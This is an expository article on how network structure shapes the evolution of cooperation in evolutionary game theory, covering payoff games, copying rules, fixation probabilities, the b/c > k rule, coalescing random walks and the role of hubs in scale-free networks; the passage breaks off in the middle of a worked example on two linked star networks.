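# How network structure affects the evolution of cooperation, fairness and norms

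## Games, imitation and the well-mixed population

Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread through a population when the success of a behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it into biology in the 1970s, and economists, sociologists and physicists have since taken it up. Its players do not have to work out the best choice, as the perfectly rational players of classical game theory do. Each has a strategy, meets others and collects a payoff, and strategies that earn more become more common.

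In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) distinguish two readings of that last step. In the genetic reading, successful individuals have more offspring, who inherit their strategy. In the cultural reading, people copy others who are doing well. Much of the mathematics is the same for both, but the cultural reading is the one that applies to norms. A norm is a behaviour or standard that most of a population follows, such as helping a neighbour, splitting money evenly or driving on the left. It evolves when a behaviour spreads by copying from a few people to most of the population. This can happen without anyone designing the norm, and the norm need not be good for the population.

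Whom an individual can copy depends on whom they meet. The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which every individual is equally likely to meet every other. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses this as the reference point for judging any other structure. But people deal mostly with friends, colleagues and neighbours, and restricting contact in this way can change which behaviour spreads.

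### The games

Cooperation here means incurring a cost so that someone else benefits. The simplest model is the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give a partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators each get b − c. But whatever the partner does, a player saves c by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0.

The donation game is one case of the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs R (the reward when both cooperate), S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector), T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator) and P (the punishment when both defect). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

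Other orderings of the payoffs give other games. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P. A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road costs c, which they share if both shovel. Sitting in the car while the other digs is best, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. In the stag hunt, R is the largest payoff. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so hunting the stag is best if the partner does the same and worst if the partner does not. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice comes first in the column heading. The stag hunt numbers come from Szabó and Fáth's review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*.

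| Game | Cooperate with a cooperator (R) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Defect on a cooperator (T) | Defect on a defector (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Stag hunt (stag = cooperate, hare = defect) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

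The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to groups. Each of n players may put an amount c into a pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If k players contribute, each contributor earns rck/n − c and everyone else earns rck/n. When r is between 1 and n, the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by not contributing. With five players, c = 1 and r = 3, everyone earns 2 if all contribute. If one player doesn't contribute, that player earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each.

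The ultimatum game is about fairness. A proposer offers a responder a share p of a sum of money, set to 1, and the responder has a smallest acceptable share q. If p is at least q, the proposer keeps 1 − p and the responder gets p; otherwise both get nothing. Szabó and Fáth report that in experiments most proposers offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders frequently turn down less than 30%. By contrast, a responder who cares only about money should take any positive offer, so a proposer should offer next to nothing.

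A coordination game, in which players do well by making the same choice, whatever it is, is enough to model conventions. The standard example is which side of the road to drive on. The stag hunt is also a coordination game, but one of its two matching choices gives players a higher payoff than the other.

### The well-mixed baseline

Take a very large well-mixed population that plays the donation game, and let x be the share of cooperators. Anyone's partner is a cooperator with probability x, so the average payoffs are

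f_C = bx − c for a cooperator, and f_D = bx for a defector.

Now suppose that each player occasionally compares notes with a random other player and, if the other earns more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Only encounters between a cooperator and a defector can change anything, and these occur at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). The share of cooperators therefore follows

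dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. Putting in the payoffs gives

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The benefit b drops out because cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population are equally likely to receive help. Their payoffs differ only by the cost of helping. The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation dies out however large b is.

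If b = 3, c = 1 and 90% of the population cooperates at the start, cooperators earn 1.7 on average and defectors earn 2.7. Cooperators fall to half the population after about 2.2 units of time and below 1% after about 6.8, while the average payoff, 2x, falls from 1.8 towards 0. Raising b to 300 would give everyone a much higher payoff at the start but would not change how quickly cooperation declines.

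In the stag hunt, by contrast, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If x is now the share of stag hunters, they earn 3x and hare hunters earn 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x. Stag hunters therefore earn more when x is above one half and less when it is below. A population that starts above one half ends with everyone hunting stag, and one that starts below ends with everyone hunting hare. Both outcomes are stable, even though everyone is better off when all hunt stag.

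In the snowdrift game, a strategy does better when it is rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, shovellers earn 2 + 0.5x and shirkers earn 3x, where x is the fraction of shovellers. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.8, and the population moves to 80% shovellers from any mixed start and stays there.

### Networks

A network, or graph, consists of nodes, which here represent individuals, and links between pairs of nodes. Individuals play with their neighbours, the nodes they are linked to, and in most models they copy only those neighbours. A node's degree is its number of links. The well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node is linked to every other.

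On a lattice the nodes sit on a grid, each linked to its nearest four or eight. A lattice is a regular network, meaning that all nodes have the same degree (modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no node sits at a border). In the standard random network every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, and most degrees are fairly close to the average. Degrees are far more unequal in a scale-free network. They follow a power law, meaning that the share of nodes with degree k falls off as k^(−γ), for a constant γ. If γ = 3, nodes with twice the degree are eight times rarer. This decline is slow enough that a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than most. The usual way to build a scale-free network is the Barabási–Albert model, which adds nodes one at a time and makes each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The star is the most unequal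 case, with a single hub linked to every other node and no links among the rest.

When degrees differ, a modeller must also either add up a player's payoffs over all games (accumulated payoff) or divide that sum by the number of games (averaged payoff). Further extensions let the links change over time (a temporal network) or replace them with groups of any size (a hypergraph).

### Rules for copying

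An update rule specifies who reconsiders their strategy and whom they copy. Many rules first convert a player's payoff π into a weight, called fitness, of 1 + wπ, where w is the strength of selection. When w = 0, payoffs do not affect copying, and strategies rise and fall by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. Under weak selection, w is slightly above 0 and payoffs bias copying only slightly. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) uses a definition in which a result holds under weak selection if it is true to first order in w as w approaches 0.

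The rules can be compared using a single example. A defector on a lattice with four neighbours per node plays the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and has an accumulated payoff of 3. One of its neighbours is a cooperator who earns 5, because three of the cooperator's own neighbours cooperate (3 × 3 − 4 × 1). The other three are defectors who earn 3 each. Let w be 0.1.

Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen individual gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place in proportion to their fitness. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) interpret this as a random person deciding to reconsider and then adopting a neighbour's strategy, with successful neighbours more likely to be copied. If our defector is chosen, its own earnings don't affect what happens next. It becomes a cooperator with probability 1.5 / (1.5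 + 3 × 1.3), or about 28%, compared with 25% if payoffs had no influence.

Birth-death updating reverses the order of death-birth updating. One individual, drawn from the whole population in proportion to fitness, passes its strategy to a random neighbour. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out that selection can favour cooperation under death-birth updating but never under birth-death.

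Pairwise comparison is the rule that simulators find cheapest to run. A player looks at one random neighbour and switches to that neighbour's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(π_neighbour − π_own)]).

Here β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the player copies with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. As β grows, the player copies better earners almost always and worse earners almost never. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* emphasises that one formula therefore covers the whole range from random drift to strict imitation. With β = 0.1, our defector would look at the cooperator one time in four and then copy it with probability 0.55, for an overall chance of about 14%.

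Under imitate-the-best, each player copies the strategy of whoever earned most among itself and its neighbours. The rule has no random element, so our defector is certain to become a cooperator. Martin Nowak and Robert May used it in 1992 in the lattice simulations that started the field, with all players updating simultaneously. Many later models update one player at a time.

### Two yardsticks

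Researchers measure the success of cooperation in two ways. Those who run simulations mostly report the equilibrium share of cooperators. They start with many players of both types, often half and half, let the population run until the share settles, and average it. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) also averaged this share over whole classes of games to get one number for all prisoner's dilemmas, another for all stag hunts, and so on.

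Proofs usually start with a single newcomer in a population of N players. If players only copy one another, a strategy that has vanished cannot return, so a finite population eventually becomes uniform and stays that way. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that the newcomer's strategy takes over. Under neutral drift, the final population is equally likely to have copied its strategy, directly or indirectly, from any of the N initial players, so ρ = 1/N. On a network with unequal degrees, the chance depends on where the newcomer starts, but Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, note that the average over random positions is still 1/N. In this sense, selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator's ρ exceeds 1/N. The critical ratio (b/c)* is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation on a given network.

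The well-mixed population has no such ratio. Cooperators do not receive their own help, so each has one cooperating partner fewer than a defector has, and the payoff gap in the defectors' favour is c + b/(N − 1). For b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100 that comes to v = 1.03. When the gap is constant, a formula that Traulsen and Hauert derive for pairwise comparison gives

ρ = (e^(βv) − 1) / (e^(βvN) − 1).

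At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.57%, compared with 1% under neutral drift and 1.6% for a lone defector among 99 cooperators. At β = 0.1, the cooperator's chance is about four in a million. A larger b lowers the cooperator's chance slightly, because it widens the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives the condition for selection to favour cooperation as −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which no positive b and c can meet.

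Cooperation fails by both measures in this game, but the two can give different results in other games. Raising the payoff for a shared stag from 3 to 3.5 lowers the tipping point of the stag hunt from 50% to 40%, so a large well-mixed population that starts half and half now ends with everyone hunting stag. Yet under weak selection, a single stag hunter among hare hunters has a fixation probability below 1/N. Traulsen and Hauert explain this with the one-third rule: in a large population, a newcomer's strategy in a coordination game has a fixation probability above 1/N only if the tipping point is below one third. This is because an invader meets its own type about a third of the time over the course of an invasion. At that mixture, stag hunters earn 1.17 and hare hunters 1.33.

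In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) proved that imitation on the complete graph quickly leads to a uniform population in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but to a long-lived mixture of strategies in the snowdrift game. One strategy must eventually reach fixation in the snowdrift game too, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the population size N. In a large population, the game's fixation probability therefore describes an event that practically never happens.

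The strength of selection also affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues ran one game under death-birth updating on a lattice of 100 × 100 players. With a selection strength of β = 0.01, the population soon drifted until all players were of one type, but at β = 0.1 it settled into a fluctuating mixture of both types. Whether selection counts as weak depends on population size too. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the one-third rule requires the population size N times the selection strength w to be small. When that product is large, a rare strategy that starts at a disadvantage has practically no chance of taking over.

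There are practical reasons for the split. Allen and colleagues point out that no efficient general method can determine which strategy succeeds on a given network under selection of arbitrary strength, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Weak selection allows exact answers, and in their simulations these stayed accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by as much as 2.5%. But the calculation still takes a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues put the largest population solved so far at about 5,000 players, whereas an ordinary laptop can simulate 160,000. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) extended what can be calculated by working out when weak selection favours cooperation from any starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors, provided everyone has the same number of neighbours.

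## Cooperation when everyone has the same few neighbours

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive help. On a network, people who copy their neighbours come to resemble them, so cooperators end up mostly beside cooperators and defectors beside defectors. More of the help that cooperators give then goes to other cooperators. Researchers call this mechanism network reciprocity, or spatial reciprocity when the network is a grid. It requires no memory, reputations or choice of partner. Whether the extra help outweighs what cooperators lose by helping depends on how many neighbours people have, how they copy and which game they play.

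### Clusters on a lattice

Nowak and May showed the effect in 1992 with very simple simulations. Every site of a square lattice holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. In each round, players play a prisoner's dilemma with the eight sites around them. In the original version they also play against themselves, which May defends in *Necessity and Chance* as reasonable if each site stands for an organised group that holds a territory. All players then update at once using the imitate-the-best rule. Nowak and May set the reward R to 1 and both S and P to 0, so only the temptation T can vary.

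When T was between 1.8 and 2, neither strategy eliminated the other. Clusters of cooperators kept growing, colliding and breaking up, but the share of cooperators stayed close to 32% for almost every starting mix. A single defector in the middle of a field of cooperators produced a sequence of symmetrical patterns that May likens to lace doilies and Persian carpets.

Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, works out the range of T that produces this regime when players do not play against themselves. If a large square block of defectors is surrounded by cooperators, a defector in the middle of one side touches three cooperators and scores 3T. The cooperators facing it touch five other cooperators and score 5, so the side retreats if 3T < 5. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators and scores 5T. It converts the cooperators around it only if it outscores their best-scoring neighbour, a cooperator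 one row further back who has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8. The corner therefore advances if 5T > 8. Both conditions hold when T is between 1.6 and about 1.67, and the block then grows at its corners while it shrinks along its sides. Playing against oneself adds one point to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's. The conditions become 3T < 6 and 5T > 9, which give the original range of 1.8 to 2.

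Cooperators survive here only if they have other cooperators as neighbours. A lone cooperator scores 0 and disappears in one round. In a block of four, each cooperator scores 3 while the defectors around the block score at most 2T, so the block expands if T is below 1.5. On a lattice of 100 × 100 players, Nowak found that cooperators still held most of the sites at T = 1.55, with an unchanging web of defectors running through them. At T = 1.70, defectors held most of the sites and only a few unchanging clusters of cooperators remained. In the ranges of T that these two values fall in, the final share of cooperators depends strongly on the starting arrangement.

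Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that the coexistence was an artefact of having everyone update at once. Nowak and May responded by rerunning the model with players who updated at different times, with some chance in whom they copied, and with sites scattered irregularly over the plane. May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad band of T, but the carpets, which depend on perfect symmetry, disappeared. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games*, systematically compared lattices with well-mixed populations and concluded that space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma over a "small but important" range of payoffs.

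### The rule b/c > k

Simulations of this kind give a different answer for each lattice and each set of payoffs. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, looked for a general threshold. They took the donation game on a network where everyone has k neighbours, with death-birth updating, weak selection and a population much larger than k. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, kc in all, and each neighbour gains b. They found that selection favours cooperation if

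b/c > k.

They could prove this exactly on a ring, where k = 2, because the descendants of a single cooperator always form one unbroken stretch. They used pair approximation for other networks, where the descendants form irregular patches with a huge number of possible arrangements. This method tracks only how often two neighbours have the same strategy and treats a person's neighbours as otherwise independent of one another.

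The derivation begins with clustering. Let q_C|C be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q_C|D the chance that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates. Under weak selection, the overall share of cooperators changes very slowly, while copying reshuffles neighbourhoods quickly. The clustering can therefore be calculated from copying alone, ignoring payoffs, by counting the links that join two cooperators.

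Suppose that a defector gives up its strategy and copies a cooperating neighbour. The new cooperator is certain to have one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied, and has on average (k − 1)q_C|D more among the rest. The network gains 1 + (k − 1)q_C|D links between cooperators. In the opposite event a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour. That neighbour was not a cooperator, so the network loses only the links to cooperators among the other k − 1, which number (k − 1)q_C|C on average. When payoffs play no part, the two events are equally common, and the number of links between cooperators settles down when gains equal losses:

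(k − 1)q_C|C = 1 + (k − 1)q_C|D.

So among k − 1 neighbours, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector has, whatever the overall share of cooperators. If k = 4 and half the population cooperates, q_C|C is 2/3 and q_C|D is 1/3, so out of every three neighbours, a cooperator has on average two who cooperate and a defector has one.

The next step is to compare payoffs. Under death-birth updating, the contest that matters is between a cooperator and a defector who both border on a vacated site. Each of them received the same from the site's last occupant, so that link cancels out of the comparison and k − 1 others remain. The cooperator still pays for all k. Their payoffs are

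π_C = b(k − 1)q_C|C − kc and π_D = b(k − 1)q_C|D,

and because the two neighbour counts differ by one,

π_C − π_D = b − kc.

The cooperator receives one more benefit b than the defector but incurs the cost c k times. With k = 4, b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. Raising b to 5 gives the cooperator 6 and the defector 5. In a well-mixed population, the defector would still earn more after the same increase.

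The share of cooperators does not appear in b − kc, so selection pushes in the same direction from the first cooperator to the last defector. For the donation game in a large population, the fixation probability that Ohtsuki and colleagues derive reduces to

ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/2)(b − kc),

which exceeds the neutral value 1/N exactly when b/c > k.

They tested the rule in simulated populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs for each data point. On rings, lattices and random networks with equal degrees, cooperation never did better than chance when b/c was below k, and sometimes b/c had to be a little above k before it did. The gap was smaller in the larger population. They also tried networks with unequal degrees, including some with hubs, and there the rule was less accurate, using the average degree as k.

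Ohtsuki and colleagues note that their result resembles Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping a relative if b/c > 1/r, where r is genetic relatedness. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r. They write that the fewer friends someone has, the more strongly that person's fate is bound to theirs. They also suggest testing the prediction by having people play a one-off prisoner's dilemma on networks with different numbers of links.

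### An exact theorem for any fixed network

Pair approximation leaves out short loops, such as two neighbours who are also neighbours of each other, and it requires N to be far larger than k. Allen and colleagues removed both restrictions and the requirement that everyone have the same degree. Their theorem gives the exact critical ratio for any fixed network under weak selection and death-birth updating. It also covers networks whose links differ in weight, where people play with and copy the neighbours on their heavier links more often.

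The proof works by tracing copying backwards. Everybody got their current strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of their own neighbours, and so on. If payoffs do not affect copying, this line of descent is a random walk on the network. When two people's strategies are traced back together, the two walks eventually meet at a common ancestor and continue as one. Mathematicians call these coalescing random walks. If two walks usually meet soon, the people they started from probably have the same strategy.

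Let p_ij be the probability that a walker at node i steps to node j, which is proportional to the weight of the link between them. Let τ_ij be the average number of steps before walkers from i and j meet. Then τ_ii = 0, and for two different nodes

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_m (p_im τ_mj + p_jm τ_im).

One of the two walkers, chosen with equal probability, takes a step. The expected wait is the time for that step plus the expected wait from the new positions. Each pair of nodes gives one such equation, and a computer can solve them together because they are linear.

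Allen and colleagues prove that τ_ij is also the expected total time that i and j have different strategies after a single newcomer appears at a random node. If A is the expected time until the population becomes uniform, i and j have the same strategy for an expected time of A − τ_ij before then.

Now take a random walk of n steps, and let t_n be the average of τ between its two ends. (The walk starts at a node picked in proportion to the total weight of its links.) A person's competitors for a vacancy are two steps away, one step to the vacant site and one step out again. Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more than those competitors:

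−c(A − t_0) + b(A − t_1) > −c(A − t_2) + b(A − t_3).

On the left, the cooperator pays the cost throughout, since t_0 = 0, and receives help for as long as its neighbours match it. On the right, the competitor pays whenever it too cooperates. It receives help from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the original cooperator. A cancels, which leaves

(b/c)* = t_2 / (t_3 − t_1).

The denominator measures how much more a cooperator resembles its neighbours than it resembles people three steps away. If the difference is zero or negative, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation.

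When everyone has k equally weighted neighbours, the times can be found by hand. Two walkers who leave the same node take N steps on average to meet again, and from this it follows that t_(n+1) = t_n + N r_n − 1, where r_n is the chance that a walk of n steps ends where it began. A walk of no steps is certain to do so, a walk of one step cannot, and a walk of two steps does so with probability 1/k. As *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) also lists them, the values are t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3. Therefore

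(b/c)* = (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

For N = 100 and k = 4, the three times are 99, 98 and 122, and the critical ratio is 98/23, or about 4.26. This ratio approaches k as N grows, so the simple rule is the large-population limit of the exact one. The exact rule also explains why b/c had to be somewhat above k in some simulations.

| Neighbours per person (k) | Critical ratio, N = 100 | Critical ratio, N = 10,000 |
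|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.01 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 196 | 40.3 |
| 50 | none | 50.5 |
| 99 | none (complete graph) | 101 |

As people have more neighbours, the threshold rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Once they are linked to half the population or more, selection never favours cooperation. This limit is easiest to see in a population split into two equal halves, where everyone is linked to every member of the other half and to no one in their own. A three-step walk then ends at a random member of the other half, just as a one-step walk does, so t_3 = t_1 and cooperators gain nothing from their neighbourhood.

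On the complete graph, k = N − 1, so the formula gives (b/c)* = −(N − 1). A negative value means that selection cannot favour cooperation but can favour spite, where individuals reduce their own payoff to harm others. For N = 100, spite that reduces the actor's payoff by 1 would spread if it inflicted a harm of more than 99. The condition, −(N − 1)c − b > 0, is the same as in the well-mixed population.

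Unequal link weights can lower the critical ratio. Suppose each person has one close partner on a link of weight s and m other neighbours on links of weight 1. For a large population, Allen and colleagues obtain a critical ratio of (s + m)²/(s² + m). With five neighbours of equal weight, the ratio is 5. If one of the five links has weight 10, it falls to about 1.9. As s grows further, it approaches 1, the point at which any cooperation that produces a net gain can spread. Dividing a population into small, nearly separate communities also lowers the ratio. If 100 people live on 25 islands of four, with full links inside each island and extremely weak ones between them, the critical ratio is about 3.1. With two islands of 50, it is 2,401. People can therefore have many acquaintances without harming cooperation, provided they mostly play with and copy a few of them.

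The critical ratio does not measure how strongly selection favours cooperation. On the network with N = 100 and k = 4, with b = 5, c = 1, averaged payoffs and a selection strength of 0.01, the theorem gives a lone cooperator a fixation probability of about 1.09%, compared with 1% under neutral drift. Selection favours cooperation here, but cooperation still dies out almost 99% of the time. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their critical ratios alone, because other factors also affect how well cooperators do on each. Coalescing walks are still a standard tool. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses them to find critical ratios when the game itself can change as people play.

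### Who competes with whom

The derivation relied on death-birth updating at one crucial point, where the competitors were two steps apart. Other update rules change this.

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' imitation updating, a random person reconsiders their strategy, as before, but can also keep it, with a probability that grows with their own payoff. The threshold rises to b/c > k + 2 because defectors on the border with a cluster of cooperators earn more than the cooperators they face, and so are less likely to switch. On a lattice with four neighbours, the benefit now has to be more than six times the cost, instead of more than four.

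Birth-death updating removes the advantage entirely. The share of cooperators changes only when someone on a border reproduces across it, so the relevant contest is between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive help from the same number of people:

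π_C − π_D = b(k − 1)(q_C|C − q_C|D) − b − kc = −kc.

The benefit has dropped out, as it did in the well-mixed population. The exact method gives the same answer. If the competitor is one step away, the comparison becomes −c(A − t_0) + b(A − t_1) > −c(A − t_1) + b(A − t_2). With the values of t_1 and t_2 for a regular network, this reduces to −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which is the well-mixed condition, whatever k is. Chen and colleagues proved that on regular networks with birth-death updating, weak selection never favours cooperation from any starting arrangement.

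Pairwise comparison also fails to favour cooperation, for the same reason, since a player decides whether to switch by comparing its payoff with a neighbour's. To first order in the strength of selection, the expected change in the share of cooperators on a regular network is proportional to the same payoff differences between neighbours as under birth-death updating, so the condition for cooperation to be favoured is the same.

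Zukewich and colleagues find it troubling that cooperation should depend on whether birth or death comes first, since natural populations do not strictly alternate one birth with one death. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four update rules on networks where every node's links have the same total weight, a class that includes all regular networks. Payoffs affect who reproduces in two of the rules and who dies in the other two. Network structure helps cooperators when payoffs affect the second event, whether that is a birth or a death, and makes no difference when they affect the first. For example, if a random person reproduces and the offspring tends to displace the neighbour with the lowest payoff, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. In the second event, the competitors are neighbours of the same site and are two steps from each other,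 whereas in the first the whole population competes and the winner then replaces an immediate neighbour.

For human behaviour, the question is how people decide to change. If someone becomes dissatisfied for unrelated reasons and then copies their most successful acquaintance, the process is close to death-birth updating. It is closer to pairwise comparison if they switch only after seeing that a particular neighbour does better, and a regular network then gives cooperators no help under weak selection. The restriction to weak selection matters because Nowak and May's lattice players also consider their own score before switching, but selection there is as strong as it can be, so a high-scoring cooperator among other cooperators can convert a defector on the border every time.

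### The snowdrift game

Network structure can also reduce cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that spatial structure often lowers the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game. A well-mixed population always keeps some cooperators in this game, so their share can fall when spatial structure is added.

When b = 3 and c = 2.5, digging takes a lot of effort relative to its benefit. A shoveller earns 1.75 with another shoveller and 0.5 with a shirker, while a shirker earns 3 with a shoveller and 0 with another shirker. The well-mixed population settles at about 29% shovellers. Shovelling spreads in this population when shovellers are very rare, because they earn 0.5 per game while nearly all shirkers earn close to nothing.

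On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, a lone shoveller earns 4 × 0.5 = 2. Its neighbours earn 3 each because it digs for them. Most shirkers earn nothing, but the shoveller can compare itself only with its neighbours, so if players copy neighbours who earn more, it stops digging. On this lattice, this happens whenever c is more than three quarters of b. Being rare is an advantage in the snowdrift game only if the people who gain from a player's digging are not its rivals.

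When digging takes less effort, shovellers do spread, but more easily from the tips of clusters than into the gaps. With c = 2, a shoveller at the tip of a thin cluster has one shovelling neighbour and earns 5. A shirker just beyond the tip earns 3 and may switch to shovelling. A shirker in the angle between two shovellers earns 6, more than the shoveller at the tip, and is less likely to switch. Hauert and Doebeli accordingly saw thin, branching filaments of cooperators, which have a long boundary for their size, with defectors in the gaps. In the spatial prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperators survive in clusters where their gains from dealing with one another outweigh their losses to defectors along the boundary, according to EvoLudo, Hauert's site of interactive simulations.

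This result also depends on who competes with whom. Ohtsuki and colleagues give conditions for any game with two strategies, which can be applied to the payoffs for b = 3 and c = 2.5 with k = 4. Weak selection works against a lone shoveller, whose fixation probability is below 1/N, both in a large well-mixed population and on the network under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, weak selection favours the shoveller, who competes with people two steps away and not with the neighbours whose road the shoveller has just cleared.

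## Scale-free networks and the effect of hubs

On a regular network, everyone plays equally often and has the same number of people to copy. In real networks of contacts, a few people, called hubs, often have many times more links than most. Researchers disagree about whether this inequality helps cooperation. Simulations that start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors have produced far more cooperation on scale-free networks than on regular ones, but calculations of fixation probabilities have shown that hubs usually raise the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs. The two approaches make different assumptions about the players' initial strategies, how payoffs are counted and how strongly payoffs affect copying.

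### Simulations that start half and half

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco began the debate in 2005, when they put players on Barabási–Albert networks and found that cooperators became the majority over the whole range of payoffs they tried, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) added the stag hunt and separated the effect of hubs from the effect of how the hubs link to one another.

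Their populations had 10,000 players with an average of four links each. They set R to 1 and P to 0, and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. In each generation, all players play once with every neighbour and add up their payoffs. Each player x then looks at one random neighbour y. If y earned more, x copies y with probability

(π_y − π_x) / (k_max D),

where k_max is the larger of their two degrees and D is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The denominator keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Nobody ever copies a neighbour who earned less. Santos and his co-authors let each population run for 10,000 generations, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, and did this 100 times for each pair of payoffs.

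The well-mixed population behaved as theory predicts in all three games. In the stag hunt, when half the population starts as cooperators, cooperators earn (1 + S)/2 per game on average and defectors earn T/2, so cooperators won only if S was greater than T − 1.

Cooperation increased in all three games on a random network with moderately unequal degrees, and increased further on a random scale-free network. There, cooperators dominated the snowdrift game at every T and survived in stag hunts with S below T − 1. On the Barabási–Albert network, defectors disappeared from the entire snowdrift range, and cooperators survived in harsher prisoner's dilemmas. The two scale-free networks have exactly the same degrees, because the random one was made by repeatedly swapping the ends of links in the Barabási–Albert network. Part of the gain therefore depends on which nodes the hubs are linked to. In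 the Barabási–Albert model, the oldest nodes become the largest hubs and also tend to link to one another.

Wu, Xu and Wang directly compared a scale-free network with a regular one in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* They used the prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0, and their regular network was a random one in which all 10,000 players had four neighbours. One of their update rules is the same as the 2006 rule when everyone has the same degree. Under that rule, as T rose towards 2, the share of cooperators on the regular network became too small to see on the graph. On a Barabási–Albert network with accumulated payoffs, cooperators remained dominant throughout.

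When S = 0, a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector, so this is the mildest possible prisoner's dilemma. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, rescaling the payoffs so that R = 1 gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Santos and colleagues found that on scale-free networks a negative S threatened cooperation more than a high T did. The results for S = 0 therefore make hubs look more helpful than they would be in most donation games.

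### Why a cooperating hub gains and a defecting hub loses

Suppose a hub in the donation game has 20 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, and that b = 3 and c = 1. If the hub cooperates, it earns 10 × 3 − 20 × 1 = 10. One of its defecting neighbours has three neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates, so this defector earns 3. The hub will not copy the defector because the defector earns less, but each time the defector compares itself with the hub, it switches to cooperation with probability (10 − 3)/(20 × 4), or about 9%. Every neighbour who switches adds 3 to the hub's payoff, which reaches 40 if they all cooperate.

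A defecting hub in the same position earns more at first, with a payoff of 30. Its neighbours copy it too, but each cooperator who switches to defection reduces the hub's payoff by 3. Once all of them have switched, the hub earns nothing, and any neighbour with a positive payoff can then convert it. A defecting hub's payoff therefore falls as its neighbours copy it, whereas a cooperating hub's payoff rises.

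Li, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*, followed this process on two stars whose hubs are linked. Each hub has 50 neighbours (49 leaves and the other hub). At the start everyone cooperates except the right-hand hub, T is 1.5, and S and P are 0. The defecting hub earns 75 and the cooperating hub 49. The right-hand leaves earn nothing and their only neighbour is the defecting hub, so under the 2006 rule they all switch to defection in the first generation. The left-hand hub has a 1 in 50 chance of comparing itself with the defecting hub and then copies it with probability 0.35, so its chance of switching in that generation is below 1%. If it keeps cooperating, it still earns 49, while the defecting hub's earnings fall to 1.5. The defecting hub can then copy the cooperating hub, but not the other way round.

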